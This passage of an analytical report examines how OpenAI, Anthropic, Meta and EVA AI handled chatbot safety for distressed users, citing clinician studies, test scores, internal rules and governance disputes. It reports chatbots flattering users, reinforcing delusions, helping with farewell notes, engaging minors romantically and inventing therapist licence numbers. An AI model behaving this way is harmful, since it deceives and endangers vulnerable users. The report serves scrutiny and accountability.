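An earlier dispute, in 2020, had ended differently. The companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. After staff debated the issue, OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Losing one outside customer probably hurt the company much less than discouraging its own users would have in 2025. Krueger later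 told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### The promise to block launches

In its May account, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on indirect measures and "qualitative signals", such as testers' impressions, even if A/B tests gave good results. This addresses the central problem with HH, and few companies have made such a specific promise to act on evidence this vague. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

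Under the promise, OpenAI still decides whether to block a release. The promise doesn't name an official who must approve the model's behaviour, give testers a right to an answer if the company overrules them, or commit OpenAI to publishing the cases in which it held back a release. If testers were uneasy about another update, the company could still decide that their unease was too slight to count.

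OpenAI's safety review for GPT-5.1 included the new mental health and emotional reliance tests announced in October 2025, according to the model's system card, a safety document published that November. But the company was still under commercial pressure. GPT-5, the default model from August, validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A tester who felt uneasy that autumn about an unusually charming model would have been objecting to something her colleagues had been told to achieve.

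### The clinicians' study of October 2025

OpenAI gave clinicians a larger role in its next round of work on distressed users. In August 2025 it said it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. By late October its Global Physician Network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who had practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them had helped with the company's mental health research. That figure doesn't show how much influence each clinician had, because it would count a psychiatrist who advised on policy for months the same as a family doctor who rated a few answers.

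Before then, OpenAI knew little about how common such conversations were. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. The October figures came from a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5. The table lists OpenAI's estimates and three measures of improvement, which used different conversations and comparisons.

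| | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| The same share of 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to hard test cases, judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
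| Automated score on hard test cases, GPT-5 in August and October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania, in the first row, is sensitive to small detection errors because the condition is so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody had the condition. Missed cases lower the estimate. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. One person can also appear in more than one column, so the shares can't be added.

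The clinicians' comparison is the most informative measure of improvement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found that the new model gave clearly fewer bad ones. However, the improvements they found were much smaller than those in the automated tests. For psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate dropped from 73% to 8%, a fall of about 89%, while the clinicians saw a fall of 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which was supposed to be worse than GPT-5, the baseline in the automated tests, so one might have expected them to find the larger improvement.

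The way OpenAI built its automated tests may be part of the explanation. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A test made of one model's failures will give that model a low score and almost any successor a higher one. The new scores also come from language models that apply OpenAI's own policies, and ChatGPT had learned from the same "taxonomies" that the company used to define a good answer. This is a good way to teach a rule, but the score then measures how well the model learned the rule, and the clinicians' smaller figure is the better guide to how much distressed users gained.

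### When clinicians disagree

Some of the clinicians' 71–77% agreement with each other would have happened by chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the clinicians called half of the answers undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.48. If they called 80% undesirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.19. OpenAI described the reliability as "fair", which seems about right.

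Clinicians can disagree this much and still be experts. Doctors in established specialities often disagree over difficult cases, and OpenAI picked difficult ones. But the disagreement makes one clinician's opinion a weak reason to delay a release, because a product manager could probably find another who disagreed. A panel's majority opinion is a stronger reason. If each answer is either acceptable or not and clinicians make mistakes independently, 74% agreement would mean that each clinician is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time.

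Voting helps much less when the disagreement is about values. One psychologist may think ChatGPT should mention a helpline whenever a user sounds hopeless, while another thinks a third mention in ten minutes will drive the user away. Polling more psychologists shows which view is more popular but does not make it correct. Someone at the company then has to choose, and the choice goes into the taxonomy as if it were a clinical fact. If experts agree about three-quarters of the time and a model scores 97% against that taxonomy, the model is following the company's choice very consistently. A useful safeguard would be to publish the answers that divided the clinicians, with the reasons on each side and the name of the person who decided.

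### What a company grading itself cannot show

Even perfect graders would have judged only ChatGPT's replies, not what users did after reading them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for months and died in February 2025. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, which a grader could mark as a success, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to someone trained to assess the risk. To find out whether ChatGPT's advice achieves this, researchers would have to learn what users did afterwards, which is difficult without invading their privacy.

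The choice of test also affects the result. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That same month, Nina Vasan and other psychiatrists at Stanford University worked with Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Vasan praised GPT-5's specific advice as "truly beautifully done", but said that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The two teams may have tested different versions or meant different things by reliability. A user's relatives could not have judged from OpenAI's percentage whether to worry about his conversations.

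In September 2026 OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Outsiders can now look for errors in the test itself, which they couldn't do with a private one, but they still depend on OpenAI to tell them how it used the results in launch decisions.

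### Who does the work at OpenAI

The October study came from the model policy research team, which Andrea Vallone had founded and led. She said there were "almost no established precedents" for its central question, how a model should respond to emotional over-reliance or early signs of distress. Before the study appeared or soon afterwards, she told colleagues that she was leaving. According to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*, she planned to go at the end of 2025, and her team would report to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, until the company found a replacement.

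Vallone joined Anthropic in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* notes that she reports there to Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 after complaining that it put new products ahead of safety. Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quotes two people familiar with her exit, who said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment, so the reason for her departure is known only second-hand. The description is still believable, because OpenAI was trying to get the same users to return more often.

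OpenAI also reorganised the Model Behavior team, whose doubts about HH had proved right. In August 2025 the team's leader, Joanne Jang, left to start another group, and OpenAI placed the remaining staff under Max Schwarzer, who led post-training, the stage that had made HH sycophantic. This might help, because testers who work alongside the engineers can object while a model is still easy to change, but they also report to the person whose work they are criticising.

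Heidecke also left in July 2026, after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Whatever their reasons, both the leader of the team behind the clinicians' study and the executive above her had left within about nine months of it. Their successors had to win product managers' trust from the beginning, which Ali and colleagues found ethics staff often have to do after a reorganisation.

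OpenAI has also created or filled more specialised jobs. It hired a forensic psychiatrist, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Says It's Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist*. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year, and Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the job covered harm to users' mental health as well as cybersecurity. By August 2026 Dr Sara Johansen was head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). Vallone had led a research team that studied how models should respond, while Johansen's title places her closer to decisions about features, such as alerts to parents. A named senior specialist is better than an anonymous group of testers because colleagues and journalists know whom to ask, though Johansen's title alone doesn't show whether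 she can stop a launch.

The company's conversation reviewers seem to have had too much work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that was responsible for searching millions of messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones. Even an influential head of policy depends on reviewers for evidence, and a backlog can delay the discovery of a new fault.

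### Anthropic's published work

Anthropic has said less about individual clinicians and more about some of its models' failures. Its Safeguards team handles user well-being, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the team as a mix of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Ryn Linthicum heads user well-being policy, and ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum* lists child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content among the subjects Linthicum's team covers. Linthicum has a master's degree in clinical psychology and previously led TikTok's global mental health policy team, so the job draws on both clinical training and trust and safety experience. Vallone works on the alignment team, which studies risks from the models themselves.

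Anthropic wrote in its December 2025 account of this work that in-house experts help decide how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations, but it did not give their number or qualifications. The company's published protocol on suicide and self-harm also refers to in-house expertise and outside partners but does not name anyone responsible for it. OpenAI has disclosed more about how many clinicians it consults, while Anthropic has disclosed more about who is in charge of well-being policy. These disclosures do not show what happens when a specialist objects.

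According to the December account, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest large model, responded appropriately in 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had newer models continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which older models had sometimes responded badly. This is harder because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

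The same kind of test for sycophancy went badly. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the conversations, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 37%. Anthropic hadn't picked conversations in which the earlier replies were wrong, so some may have needed no correction, and the right score is unknown. But the company thinks there is considerable room for improvement. It said it had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. Anthropic, too, had weighed users' comfort against correction, but it had a test for the problem and published the unfavourable result, whereas OpenAI had launched HH without such a test.

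Anthropic also released Petri, a version of its automated test for sycophancy and other faults, so that anyone can compare models. When Anthropic ran the comparison in November 2025, its own models had the best sycophancy scores. The company wrote the test and may have trained its models with similar ideas in mind, so a good result on an independent test would be more convincing.

### Outside tests in 2026

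In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research group, published a test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. A working group of more than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 kinds of behaviour to look for, and automated judges scored the conversations. Three of the companies gave Transluce special access under agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about how real users talk to their chatbots. This made the simulations more realistic but left Transluce partly dependent on the companies it was judging. Transluce published a template of the agreements along with its transcripts and scores so that others could check its work.

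Transluce's results largely support what the companies had claimed. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of the simulated conversations, compared with 2–36% for the newest models. Transluce found almost no cases of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide, but they did worse when a user expressed distress through an ordinary task. For example, they would still help with a short story about suicide when details suggested that the story might be about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. A test that used only direct statements about suicide would miss much of this. Transluce also found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the plain models that developers use, apart from the banners that point to crisis services.

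Other reviewers who examined the products were less satisfied. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting up Trusted Contact could be difficult for someone in a crisis. Reviewing alerts within an hour does not help users who never find the setting. Common Sense Media credited Claude with providing crisis resources when users mention self-harm, but judged it unsafe for teenagers who want emotional support. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, which reduces the problem if teenagers follow the rule.

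In October 2026, Common Sense Media called OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said it was working with more than 260 mental health experts. The experts may have missed the faults, or they may have warned the company and been overruled, as the testers were over HH.

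## Sign-off at Meta and outside advice at OpenAI

Several departments and an ethicist at Meta formally approved the rules for its chatbots, so the company had a record of who had accepted them. OpenAI set up a council of outside experts who could advise it about ChatGPT but couldn't approve or veto anything. Both arrangements ran into trouble over romantic and sexual conversations with chatbots, which involved children in Meta's case and adults in OpenAI's.

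### The rules that Meta's staff approved

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which covered the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, describes more than 200 pages of rules on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example allowed it to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of the child was a masterpiece. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

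Other passages let Meta AI argue that black people are less intelligent than white people, or make up a story that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, as long as it added that the story was untrue. Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech at Stanford Law School, pointed out that producing such material is different from letting a user post it. A standard based on what the company will tolerate may be enough for users' posts, but it is therefore too low for the company's own chatbot.

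According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist, whom Reuters did not name.

### What an ethicist's signature proves

Meta confirmed the document was genuine, but its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples about children were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies against sexualising children. If he is right, three departments and an ethicist approved the document without correcting an error about flirting with eight-year-olds; otherwise, they knowingly approved the rule. The age limit of 13 makes a slip harder to believe, because someone had evidently considered which compliments to a child went too far.

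The approval alone doesn't show what the ethicist thought. The ethicist may have read every example and agreed, skimmed the 200 pages, or objected to the passages on children and been overruled. The document also said the standards weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a reviewer might have thought they were approving an outer limit rather than the behaviour Meta wanted. But outer limits still affect training, because a contractor who graded answers by these rules would have had to pass a romantic reply to a child, and training would then have done less to discourage such replies.

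Sharing approval among departments may have made each reviewer less careful. A lawyer would ask whether a rule exposed Meta to a lawsuit, and an engineer whether a model could follow it. Either could assume the ethicist had considered whether the rule was right, while the ethicist could assume nobody would send her a document containing something so obviously wrong.

How much confidence an ethicist's sign-off justifies depends on how often she refuses to give it. As an invented example, suppose one set of rules in five has a serious flaw, and she approves 98% of the sound sets and 90% of the flawed ones. A set she approves still has about a 19% chance of a serious flaw, down from 20%. If she approved just 30% of the flawed sets, that chance would fall to about 7%. A company that wants credit for its ethicist's approval could publish how many proposals she has rejected or sent back, and what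 happened to them afterwards.

### Pressure from the chief executive

Even a firm refusal might not have been enough at Meta. Common Dreams quotes a Reuters passage in which two people describe 2024 meetings where chief executive Mark Zuckerberg scolded product managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

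New Mexico's attorney general obtained further evidence, including internal emails and messages, in a lawsuit against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that, according to these documents, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, calling it a "Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had also warned that sexual conversations could become a leading use of the chatbots among teenagers.

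Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so they show what colleagues thought he had decided. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* adds that he wanted looser limits than the safety teams did but would have blocked explicit conversations with younger teenagers, according to an internal summary from February 2024. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. But if the messages are accurate, Zuckerberg had overruled the safety staff and wanted the companions released faster, and he would probably also have ruled on the objection of an ethicist who refused to sign.

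### What Meta changed

Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. In April 2025, the campaign group ParentsTogether Action had already drawn public attention to sexual role-play between Meta's chatbots and teenagers, which the Wall Street Journal had reported. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office complained that the company had not changed the rules until journalists exposed them. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had questioned, and the company declined to release the new version of the rules.

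Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to direct them to professional help instead. It also restricted their access to personas such as "Step Mom". A spokeswoman called these "interim changes", according to The Decoder (2025). In October the company previewed controls that would let parents turn off their children's private chats with AI characters. On 23 January 2026, three days before the New Mexico documents became public, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026) reports that the suspension would last until Meta had built a new version with parental controls.

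Correcting the rules would not have been enough, because the chatbots often broke them. In internal tests, they failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, an Axios report from the New Mexico trial in February 2026. Such tests usually consist of difficult cases, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% of ordinary conversations with teenagers went wrong. An ethicist who saw only the written rules would not have known about these failures.

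### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025, two months after the Reuters story about Meta. The eight original members were all specialists in health, psychology or people's use of technology. They included David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital; Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech; David Mohr, who researches digital treatment for depression and anxiety; and Robert Ross, who had been a paediatrician before he ran a large health foundation.

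By June 2026 OpenAI listed only six members on the same page. The missing two were Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, and Sara Johansen of Stanford, who had started her policy job at OpenAI by August. Johansen probably gained influence over the product by joining the company, but she gave up an outsider's independence.

The council's job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI, through regular check-ins and meetings. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Before formally creating the council, OpenAI had asked some of its future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their comments made the wording of those alerts more caring. Their advice was useful, but it concerned a feature OpenAI already wanted, and the company gave up little by following it.

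Critics noticed that the council had no suicide prevention expert. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that OpenAI had been trying to make ChatGPT safer since a lawsuit accused the chatbot of acting as a teenager's "suicide coach". An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025), which drew on the suicide prevention researcher Ursula Whiteside, called the company's safety measures "meaningless public relations gestures".

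The council that discussed OpenAI's general approach had no suicide prevention specialist, although the company's separate network of clinicians included people who worked in crisis intervention. A specialist might have asked, for example, what a chatbot should do if a user says during a romantic scene that he wants to die. If it drops the character at once, he may feel rejected, but if it stays in character, he may not take its advice to call a crisis line seriously. Suicide still came up in the council's dispute with OpenAI three months later.

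### The dispute over adult mode

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. According to Dataconomy, he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults". *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) mentions Elon Musk's xAI as one of the competitors that had already moved in this direction. Altman had not warned his staff about the post. OpenAI first planned to release the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026.

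In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans, and the members objected unanimously. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, they argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it would go ahead anyway.

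Minors might not have needed any tricks to get into adult mode. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software, which at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million teenagers, although many would never have asked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be perfect, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

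In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. The Journal reported the council's objections later that month. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). But OpenAI had not ruled the feature out, and it kept working on separating teenagers from adults. In August it began trying to enrol all young users automatically in a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, 2026). If OpenAI gets better at separating the two groups,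 that will weaken the council's argument about minors but not its argument about dependence.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, had also opposed adult mode. Her team wrote the rules for how people could use the company's products. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, the same month the council objected. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal in February, and Ropek (2026) summarized that report for TechCrunch in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired*.

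The stated reason for Beiermeister's dismissal was that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". According to Futurism, OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. She had told colleagues before her dismissal that she opposed the feature, but the timing doesn't show that she was dismissed for opposing it. The reports also don't establish whether the accusation is true.

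The dismissal could discourage other staff from objecting even if OpenAI acted fairly, since most of them know no more about it than outsiders do. An independent review whenever a person with safety duties is dismissed would protect employees who were dismissed for objecting, and would help the company show its staff that it had acted properly if the dismissal was for another reason.

### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

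OpenAI had many reasons to give up adult mode by late March, and the reports differ on which mattered most. Engineers had trained ChatGPT's models to avoid sexual content and found this hard to reverse safely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. It puts the age software's error rate at about 10%, slightly lower than the Journal's figure.

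Employees worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme requests and the loss of users' real relationships. Some also doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests the investors' objection may have been decisive, while heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* describes investors and internal resistance as jointly decisive.

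The company's strategy was changing too. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) describes an effort to shed projects that executives considered peripheral. The closure of Sora suggests that adult mode might have been cut that week even if nobody had raised safety objections. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just told investors that these were among the main risks to its business.

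The council's share is the hardest to judge. Its objection wasn't enough by itself, because OpenAI heard it in January and carried on. AFP's summary of the Financial Times report attributes the opposition to staff and investors and doesn't mention the council, whereas The Next Web includes the advisers. Publicity about the objection may have added to the pressure in the last weeks, but it came after the early March delay and so can't explain it. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* reports that people inside the company were already debating whether to scrap the feature by the time of the delay.

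On the other hand, OpenAI said it would study emotional attachment before deciding, and attachment was one of the council's two main concerns. The council may also have helped without anyone reporting it, since an employee with doubts could have told her manager that all eight outside experts agreed with her. But staff had already raised much the same concern, and a company may cite research when its real reason is that investors are unhappy. The evidence supports saying that the council was right to warn OpenAI about the age problem and that the company later did what the council wanted, but it doesn't show that the council was the reason.

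### The case for advice without a vote

The dispute also provides some evidence in favour of advisory bodies. Most of the council's members have careers elsewhere, so unlike Beiermeister's team, they could oppose the chief executive's plan without risking their main job. OpenAI chose the advisers and could presumably replace them, but they were independent enough to object unanimously to a feature that Altman had already promised in public.

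Advisers may also speak more frankly if their advice isn't binding. A member with a formal vote might worry about being sued over the result, so she would probably speak through a lawyer and be unlikely to use a phrase like "sexy suicide coach". A company that had to obey its council would also have a strong reason to choose agreeable members.

The best argument for leaving the decision with management is that the decision involves more than psychology. Psychologists can estimate how many adults would become dependent on an erotic chatbot, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other adults may take for pleasure. Altman had a point when he wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". Managers also control the budget and the engineers, and a court can hold their company liable. If a council could overrule managers, they could blame the council when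 something went wrong, much as Twitter's outside advisers took the blame for its failures.

These arguments justify denying the council a veto, but not keeping its advice secret. The public learned of the January objection only through the press, and leaks are a poor way to make advice count, because members who expect them will speak more guardedly. When OpenAI makes a decision, it could publish a short summary of the council's advice and its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Members could still be blunt if the summary didn't say who said what.

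The reply would need to come from a named person. When OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left in July 2026, a spokesperson said that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" at the company. Bakalar had similarly said that no AI developer should depend on one person as its "moral centre". Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had not replaced her. She was previously chief ethicist at Meta, although Reuters' account does not show that she approved the chatbot rules.

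Both of them are right that engineers should think about ethics too. But when OpenAI says it remains responsible for its decisions, the person responsible could be any of thousands. In January 2026, someone there heard eight experts object to adult mode and decided to continue. Neither that person's name nor the reasons are public.

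## A therapist recruited by a companion app, and what a licence adds

In the summer of 2026, the companion app EVA AI advertised for an "AI Companionship Therapist", a licensed therapist or counsellor who would help people explore their relationships with AI partners. Unlike OpenAI's outside experts, who advised on rules for hundreds of millions of people, this therapist would work with clients directly. The job is remote and flexible and pays $200 a session. Applicants need no experience with AI because the company promises to teach them about it. When the writer Markus Brinsa examined the company's page in late August for his site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, EVA AI was still taking applications, although some headlines had already reported a hire. Would-be clients could join a waiting list on the same page.

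EVA AI supported the idea with a survey of 1,000 adults who have AI partners. TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong* (2026) reports that 72% wished for therapists who specialise in such relationships, 68% said an argument with their AI affected the rest of their day, and 63% had hidden the relationship for fear of being judged. Brinsa found no public account of the survey's methods, so the percentages may describe only the app's most enthusiastic users. The need is still plausible, because someone who expects an ordinary therapist to laugh at him may talk more freely to one who took the job knowing that clients would talk about their AI partners.

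### How EVA AI earns money from attachment

The app's store listing, Novi Limited's *EVA AI Soulmate*, advertises a character who remembers "the little things" and includes the line "You get closer over time." Users pay for memberships and for "neurons", an in-app currency sold at $9.99 for 500 or $29.99 for 2,000. Brinsa found that reading one romantic message cost two neurons, or three to four cents. Reading 50 such messages a day would cost roughly $550 to $730 a year, 11 to 15 times the price of a $47.99 annual membership. The client who most needs the therapist could easily be one of the company's highest-spending customers.

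One session costs more than four of those annual memberships. If clients pay for it and EVA AI takes a share, the company will earn money both from the attachment and from treating it. TechRadar wrote that the therapist could "charge" $200, which suggests that clients pay, but Brinsa found nothing on the company's page that settled the question.

### Advice to leave, session notes and reports to the product team

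A licensed therapist has to put her client's welfare first, so if the app is making him ill, she should tell him to stop using it. EVA AI has not said whether she may do so or refer him to an independent colleague. The company could discourage such advice without an explicit ban, which would be hard to defend. Suppose she sees 20 clients from the waiting list and advises six to delete the app. The company could send the next 20 to someone else, and since it pays by the session, her income would stop without anyone dismissing her.

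The company can also choose a therapist who already shares its views. Its current relationship expert, the psychotherapist Jaime Bronstein, told TechRadar that jealousy over an AI partner is "actually a very positive thing", because a client can work through the lack of confidence behind it. Many therapists would agree, and nothing suggests that EVA AI told her to say it. She also warned that treating an AI relationship as a game can be dangerous, yet the company's launch text on Product Hunt's *EVA AI* page describes the app as "a relationship roleplay game" with a mood system and levels. Her warning is a reason to change the product, but a therapist treating individual clients can only help them cope with it.

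If the therapist kept her session notes on EVA AI's systems, her promise of confidentiality would depend partly on the company's. According to the store listing, the app may link a user's messages, purchases and location to his identity. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, warned in a 2024 privacy review that the company could change its policy at its own discretion. Even without the notes, a booking made through the app would reveal who was in therapy, and a marketing team could offer those people a discount in the week they tried to leave the app. She could avoid most of this by keeping her own records and sending the company an invoice that lists only the number of sessions.

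Strict confidentiality would also keep useful evidence from the product team. If nine of her 20 clients described a character who says she is hurt whenever they log off, the therapist could, with their consent, report the pattern without names. She would know what users did after the conversation ended, which OpenAI's graders could not see. But EVA AI has not said that anyone must read or answer such a report. Brinsa thinks the role should be judged by whether the therapist can recommend leaving the app and whether problems that recur in therapy can force changes to it. Both are good tests, and a contract could meet them with two short clauses.

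### What a clinical licence brings

A licence is evidence of training that the employer didn't provide. In California, for example, a clinical social worker needs a master's degree and 3,000 hours of supervised experience, and must pass two exams. According to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), licensed providers, unlike chatbots, also follow a professional code of ethics, must report potential harm to the client or others, typically have to continue their education, and answer to a state board.

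The board is the most important of these for a client, because he can complain to it without the company's permission. It can investigate the therapist and, in a serious case, end her career. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* contrasts this with AI therapy apps, which can miss a teenager's suicidal crisis with no professional consequences. Anyone can also check a licence on a state board's website. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* found that user-made chatbots invented licence numbers when pressed for credentials. A client who looked up one of those numbers would find no such therapist.

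Some states now reserve therapy for people. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Mario Treto Jr., the head of Illinois's licensing department, told Fortune (2025) that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". A California bill would let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, according to *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026). Elsewhere, clients may have less protection than they think. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association (APA) told KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* that "therapy" is not a legally protected term and that federal patient privacy law doesn't cover the apps.

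A licence also applies only in the jurisdiction that issued it. A therapist generally needs one where the client is, so a Californian therapist who took a client in Madrid might be practising illegally, and the client would have trouble finding a board to hear a complaint. EVA AI's app is available in English, French and Spanish, but its advertisement did not specify where the therapist would work.

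### What a licence does not bring

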